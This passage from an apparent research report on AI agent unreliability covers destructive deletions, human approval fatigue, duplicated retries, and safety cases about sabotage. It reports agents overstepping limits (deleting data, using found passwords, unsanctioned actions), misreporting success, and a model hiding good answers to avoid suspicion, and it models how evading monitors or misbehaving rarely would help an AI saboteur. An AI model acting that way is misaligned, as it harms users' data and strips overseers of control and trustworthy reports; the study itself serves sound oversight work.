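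All 65 actions were unnecessary, which is unsurprising because a judge would hardly call a necessary deletion unsafe. The number of such actions is uncertain. Of the 1,147 solved runs, one judge counted 3 with an irreversible, destructive action (0.3%) and the other counted 14 (1.2%). Both judges were Gemini models, so they may also have missed some of the same cases. Rahman and colleagues report that the judges agreed on the general character of the actions.

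Of the flagged actions, 54% were in steps that the human annotators had marked correct. The annotators marked a step wrong only if it led the task astray, and an agent can delete someone's data without doing that. A verifier trained on these labels could therefore learn to overlook this kind of harm. Simple pattern matching would have missed 77% of the flagged actions, presumably because it was narrower than the audit's own keyword search.

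Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two causes that fit many of these cases. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it finds. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both. Unlike a miscopied digit, either error could easily recur whenever an agent meets a similar obstacle.

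### How closely people watch

People can stop a destructive action if the agent asks first and they read the request. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. This does not prove that they are careless, because if dangerous requests are rare, a user could refuse all of them and still accept 93% overall. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In its internal traffic, OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", even though a Python program can do almost anything.

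Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept a log of what their agents did.

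Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users probably hear about more incidents. The survey did not use a random sample, and the developers were describing their own habits.

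Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, so they seem to watch the agent more as they approve fewer of its actions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found interruptions in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and users objected to the agent's response after about 46% of prompts. Watching is a reasonable way to catch an agent that is slowly drifting off its task, but it is little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

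Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, though most were presumably what the user wanted. Claude made these estimates by looking at each action on its own, often without knowing whether a backup existed or whether someone would check the work later. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in very simple ones (87%), even though agents are more likely to fail at complex tasks.

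These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026, and companies have since automated much of the approval process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. In Anthropic's tests, it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations. Automated review avoids the problem of human fatigue, but a reviewer built on a language model may make the same mistake as the agent about what a command will delete.

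Projects also accept some of agents' finished work without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined a small sample of 230 code changes that agents had proposed and projects had accepted in May and early June 2026, and found that 44% had received no human review.

### When a retry repeats the damage

Retrying an action can do harm if the first attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and the connection times out. The request may have been lost, or the charge may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and other services. When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked the records before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the check found nothing,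 and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot distinguish it from one that will never arrive. An agent that always completes the task when a request never arrives must send it again at some point, so it will create a duplicate if the original request is delayed long enough. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. When Li used delays of up to two hours, a rule that waited an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

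A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key only once, even if it arrives several times. Offering keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate.

Without keys, this failure is highly systematic. When Li ran 868 cases twice, the two runs agreed 96% of the time on whether there was a duplicate. When the network itself delivered a request twice, eight of the nine models had duplicates in 74% or 75% of runs, so changing the model would not have helped. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so the user might learn of the duplicate only when a customer complains.

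*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) combined failed requests of this kind with three other hazards, such as messages from other people that contradict the user. With all four hazards present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Retrying helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44% of the tasks at least once in four attempts with the hazards, compared with 93% in a single attempt without them.

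### Why agents are hard to roll back

Ordinary software can retry safely because it sends exactly the same request each time, which lets the service recognise the repeat. An agent restored to an earlier point writes its request again, and the wording may change. It might first pay $200 to "Nile Plumbing" and then, after the restore, pay $200 to "Nile Plumbing Ltd, invoice 31". A service that compares the two requests would treat them as different payments. Wang and colleagues, who traced the 95 failed runs by teams of agents, point out that a key calculated from the first request may not match the second. Li saw two retries where the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

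Restoring the agent also leaves its effects on the outside world in place. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wiping the agent's memory would have let it start again, but its account would still have had the wrong name.

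*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that a restored agent may send a payment twice or reuse a permission it has already used up. To prevent this, the system has to record each irreversible action and give the restored agent the recorded result instead of letting it repeat the action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll an agent back.

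### Safeguards that do not depend on the cause

The most dependable safeguards limit what an action can do, so it matters less why the agent took it.

| Safeguard | Random slip | Systematic error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rechecks its action | Often works | Often fails, because the agent still has the same wrong belief | The action may already have taken effect |
| A person confirms the action | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the person knows what the agent has misunderstood | People tire of frequent requests |
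| Access limited to the task | Works | Works | The agent may find a broader token |
| Staged changes or delayed deletion | Works | Works | Some commands may bypass the delay |
| Separate backups | Works | Works, but the agent may delete the data again | Backups cannot recall an email or a payment |
| Idempotency keys | Prevent duplicates | Prevent duplicates | The agent must reuse the original key |

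After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs and delayed the deletion of backups. Had these rules been in place earlier, PocketOS could have undone the deletion on its own, whether the error behind it was random or systematic. Railway's website also lists changes so that a person can review them before any take effect.

Such a list may make human confirmation more useful, because it shows people what will change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to live systems without checking them, though these developers may simply be more careful people. Agents also need to ask at the right moments, and 65% of the developers surveyed wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

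Asking a simulated human operator worked fairly well in Li's tests when the agents knew they could not find the answer themselves. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs where the request had gone through or was still on its way. They produced duplicates in 13% of cases, compared with 28% to 31% when they could look up the records and trusted what they found.

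A delay protects data only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. The PocketOS deletion took the whole service down, so its owner knew at once. If an agent clears a directory while working on a task and still gets a passing result, nobody has a reason to check, and 48 hours may go by before anyone needs the missing files.

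## How much protection unreliability gives under each pattern

Delays, backups and restricted access protect people from an agent's mistakes. Developers have also counted the mistakes as protection against long harmful projects. How much they protect depends on whether an attacker can respond to a failure by trying again, choosing another target or asking someone for help.

### How one developer changed its argument

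A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a type called an inability argument, which holds that an AI could not cause unacceptable harm even if its developer released it without restrictions. A red team, whose members think like attackers, lists ways that users or the AI itself might cause such harm. The team then designs proxy tasks such that an AI that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer trains the model further on these tasks so that failure reflects a lack of ability rather than a lack of practice. The argument still works only if the model will stay incapable while it is in use and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

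*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched such a case for the models of the time, without claiming it would be sufficient, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to cyberattacks. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments, but these arguments get harder to make as AI becomes more autonomous, because the AI might obtain tools and access that nobody meant to give it.

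Anthropic (2025) made unreliability the first of three main claims in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It occasionally got two-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would therefore probably fail at complicated sabotage, and would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice. This was strong reassurance about long plans but weaker about harm from a single action. Anthropic was least able to rule out that the model would deliberately leak company secrets.

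In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable but suggested that very expensive software, such as a vote among 1,000 samples, might make the model reliable on many hour-long programming tasks. METR did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, because the method was impractical and serious sabotage would require much more than an hour of programming.

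Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still relied partly on limited reliability in its case for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the evidence looked like slips, such as miscalculated dates and accidentally deleted files. Other evidence looked like systematic deficits. Staff said the model could not manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and struggled to revise its work when new information arrived. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought it could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even so, Anthropic called its case for ruling out a higher level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model".

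By April, Anthropic had largely given up the general argument. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it judged that Claude Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in the company's sabotage scenarios, given enough computing, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic now made only the narrower claim that the model could not do these things secretly and get them right without retries. In August, the first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed.

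In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer had room to measure improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

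### Retries and the risk of getting caught

Anthropic's argument used to be that a model would fail, and is now mostly that a model would get caught. A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p* and end in terminal failure with probability *d*. After any other result, the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success, *S*, is then

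*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *d*) × *S*

because an attempt that ends neither way leaves the attacker where they started. Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *d*)

The table uses a success rate of 5% per attempt throughout.

| Chance of terminal failure per attempt | Success within ten attempts | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 45% | 10% | 10% |

A measured success rate of 5% could therefore mean almost any level of protection. On AISI's undefended networks, for example, *d* was zero.

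The odds of eventual success are *p* to *d*, so halving *d*, the risk of getting caught, helps an attacker exactly as much as doubling *p*, the chance of success. If *p* is 5% and *d* is 45%, either change raises eventual success from 10% to 18%. An agent that gets no better at breaking in but learns to stop before it sets off an alarm has become more dangerous, and a test that measures only completed attacks would miss the change.

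In practice, *p* and *d* change between attempts. A failed break-in may prompt the defender to fix a weakness, or the attacker may learn something useful from it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

### Moving on to another target

The calculation changes if the agent has a fixed deficit. Suppose it always succeeds against 5% of targets and never against the rest, because they require a technique it lacks. With one attempt per target, a tester would again measure a success rate of 5%. But an attacker who wants to get into one particular network has a 5% chance however many times they try, even if nobody is monitoring the network.

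Many criminals do not mind whose data they steal, though, so they can move on to a new target after each failure. For them, it makes no difference whether slips or deficits cause the failures, because each new target gives them an independent chance of success. Such an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success after 14 targets and a 90% chance after 45. At the same success rate per target, a group that attacked about 30 organisations, as in the spying campaign that used Claude, would get into at least one 79% of the time. If each attempt also carries a risk *d* of ending the whole campaign, the chance of eventual success is again *p* / (*p* + *d*).

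Switching targets is less useful when the targets have the same defences. If every hospital in a country runs the same software, an agent may be able to break into nearly all of them or nearly none. The agent's planning deficit then protects hospitals well until someone finds a way around it, which exposes them all at once.

### What one human step is worth

Human help can remove a deficit much more easily than it can remove slips. If an agent completes a ten-step attack 5% of the time and slips are equally likely at every step, each step succeeds about 74% of the time. A person who does one step perfectly then raises the overall success rate only to 6.7%. If the agent has the same 5% success rate but every failure happens at the tenth step, a person who does that step raises the rate to 100%.

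The average success rate is the same in both cases, so it does not show how much an expert could help. The expert may not have to do the step themselves. Good advice can be enough, as it was for GPT-6.1 Sol in the simulated lamp project.

### How quickly each kind of protection disappears

Protection that depends on slips weakens as agents become more reliable. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. With a constant hazard, an agent would complete a task ten times as long as its horizon about once in 1,000 attempts. The next table shows how this success rate changes if the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace and each attempt has a 5% chance of terminal failure.

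| Months from now | Success on one attempt | Eventual success with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 3.6 | 3% | 38% |
| 7.2 | 18% | 78% |
| 10.8 | 42% | 89% |

Most of the protection disappears within about seven months, even though the horizon grows at a steady rate. The real figures would differ because METR's data may not fit a constant hazard and attempts at the same task often fail together. A developer could still use such a forecast to decide when to strengthen other safeguards.

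A deficit is harder to forecast because it may not shrink gradually. In February, Anthropic's staff complained that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, and the weakness in judgement persisted in November, when METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed tests useful. At the current pace, horizons would have grown more than fivefold in those nine months. One plausible reason, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. A training method that solved this problem might improve many kinds of judgement at once.

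Other deficits have already disappeared quickly. Training models to reason at length made them much better at the classical planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues created. New software can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Anthropic tested how much faster Opus 4.6 could make a piece of low-level code run, and treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model fell short of that threshold with the standard set-up, but a new set-up more than doubled its result, to a 427-fold speedup.

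Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its August report that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. So a planning deficit may protect people for longer than random slips do, but it is hard to predict when it will end from how long it has lasted.

### When the AI itself is the attacker

A criminal who uses an agent can restart it, help it and choose an easier victim. An AI acting against its own developer has only one target and usually no human helper, and getting caught may also prevent later attempts. Anthropic argued in February that even a few clear, detected acts of sabotage could lead it to modify the model, monitor it more closely or remove it from important work.

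Unreliability therefore matters more here, especially for plans that require many hidden actions. SHADE-Arena, one of Anthropic's tests, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. If every action in a real plan had an independent 18% chance of success, the model would complete five in a row about once in 5,000 tries.

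An AI might improve these odds by waiting for a good opportunity. Anthropic tested this by telling Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident of staying hidden. With the best version of the instruction, the model attempted only one of the SHADE-Arena tasks and succeeded on it about 35% of the time. On a second test, the same instruction made its attempts less successful. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably recognise good opportunities, but acknowledged that neither test closely matches real sabotage. The tests may also be too hard in one respect, because putting the secret task in the model's instructions may make the model more likely to mention it.

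Another strategy is to misbehave very rarely. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without doing so, but it would misbehave about 100 times in a million real ones. Mythos Preview was worse than earlier Claude models at acting at a chosen low rate. No model Anthropic tested could do this in more realistic conditions without an obvious source of randomness or a strategy for producing it.

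The AI's main advantage is that it can run as many copies, so how fast people respond can matter as much as how reliable the agent is. Suppose again that each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 5% chance of detection. If the developer stops every copy at the first detection, the chance of eventual success is 50%, whether there are two copies or a thousand. If the developer acts only after the third detection, the chance rises to 88%. If 100 copies each make an attempt before anyone can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%.

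Anthropic expected copies to have trouble coordinating in secret, arguing that if a plan spread to hundreds of them over a few days, a person would probably find it in time to stop most catastrophes. But *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents cooperated before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who noticed early signs let the tests continue. In the formula, *d* should therefore include only detections that lead someone to stop the attack.

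Unreliability can even help an AI that wants to cause harm slowly. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model deliberately does poor safety research by writing buggy code, reporting false data or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each action is easy, and supervisors who often see the model make honest mistakes have little reason to suspect a deliberate one. Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to want to do this, and rated monitoring as only weak protection.

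### Should anyone rely on unreliability?

The best argument for relying on an AI's unreliability is that a real inability protects against harm whatever the AI or its user wants, even if a monitor breaks or someone steals the model. For a model that anyone can download, it may be the only protection a developer can offer, because the developer can't watch the copies or shut them down. But users can also retrain such a model and run it as often as they like, so the inability has to persist through retraining and repeated attempts.

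Unreliability is also hard to fake across a wide range of work. Anthropic trains its models intensively to make fewer errors, and each generation has improved gradually. Opus 4 could have been secretly reliable only if models had gone from truly unreliable to both reliable and deceptive in one step. METR was less sure, because a model might gain by hiding its abilities until it had a better opportunity to use them. There has been at least one small example of such behaviour. In a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers, all obtained unfairly, and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

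A more practical objection is that testers measure unreliability with a particular budget and particular software, while attackers can use a larger budget and better software. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model before they know how it behaves in public use. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if people had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

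Unreliability is a reasonable part of the case that an AI could not carry out a long secret plan against a developer that watches it closely and reacts quickly, but it is a poor reason to think a model is safe when used by people who can retry without being seen. It also offers no protection from accidents, since an agent that is too unreliable to finish a project can still delete a database.

### What evaluators should report

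Evaluators, the people who test models for dangerous abilities, could make the remaining protection much easier to judge. They should report the best result from many attempts, along with the average and the cost, because a few failures do not prove that a task is beyond a model. They should also report how many attempts would have set off an alarm in a defended system, because nobody can work out how much retries help without knowing *d*.

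Evaluators should list where each attempt stopped. If ten attempts all stop at the same step, an evaluator can complete that step for the agent and let it continue. This shows how much a human helper would add and whether the agent gets stuck again at a later step. Evaluators should also report results for each target, since an agent that always succeeds against the same one of 20 networks poses a different danger from one that has a 5% chance of success against any of them.

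Evaluators need to run a test repeatedly to measure harmful behaviour, just as they do to measure ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity test. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test only three times would see no such action about half the time.

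Every result needs a date and a description of the software and budget used in the test. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the agents in a year-old test will have horizons about a tenth as long as those of current agents.
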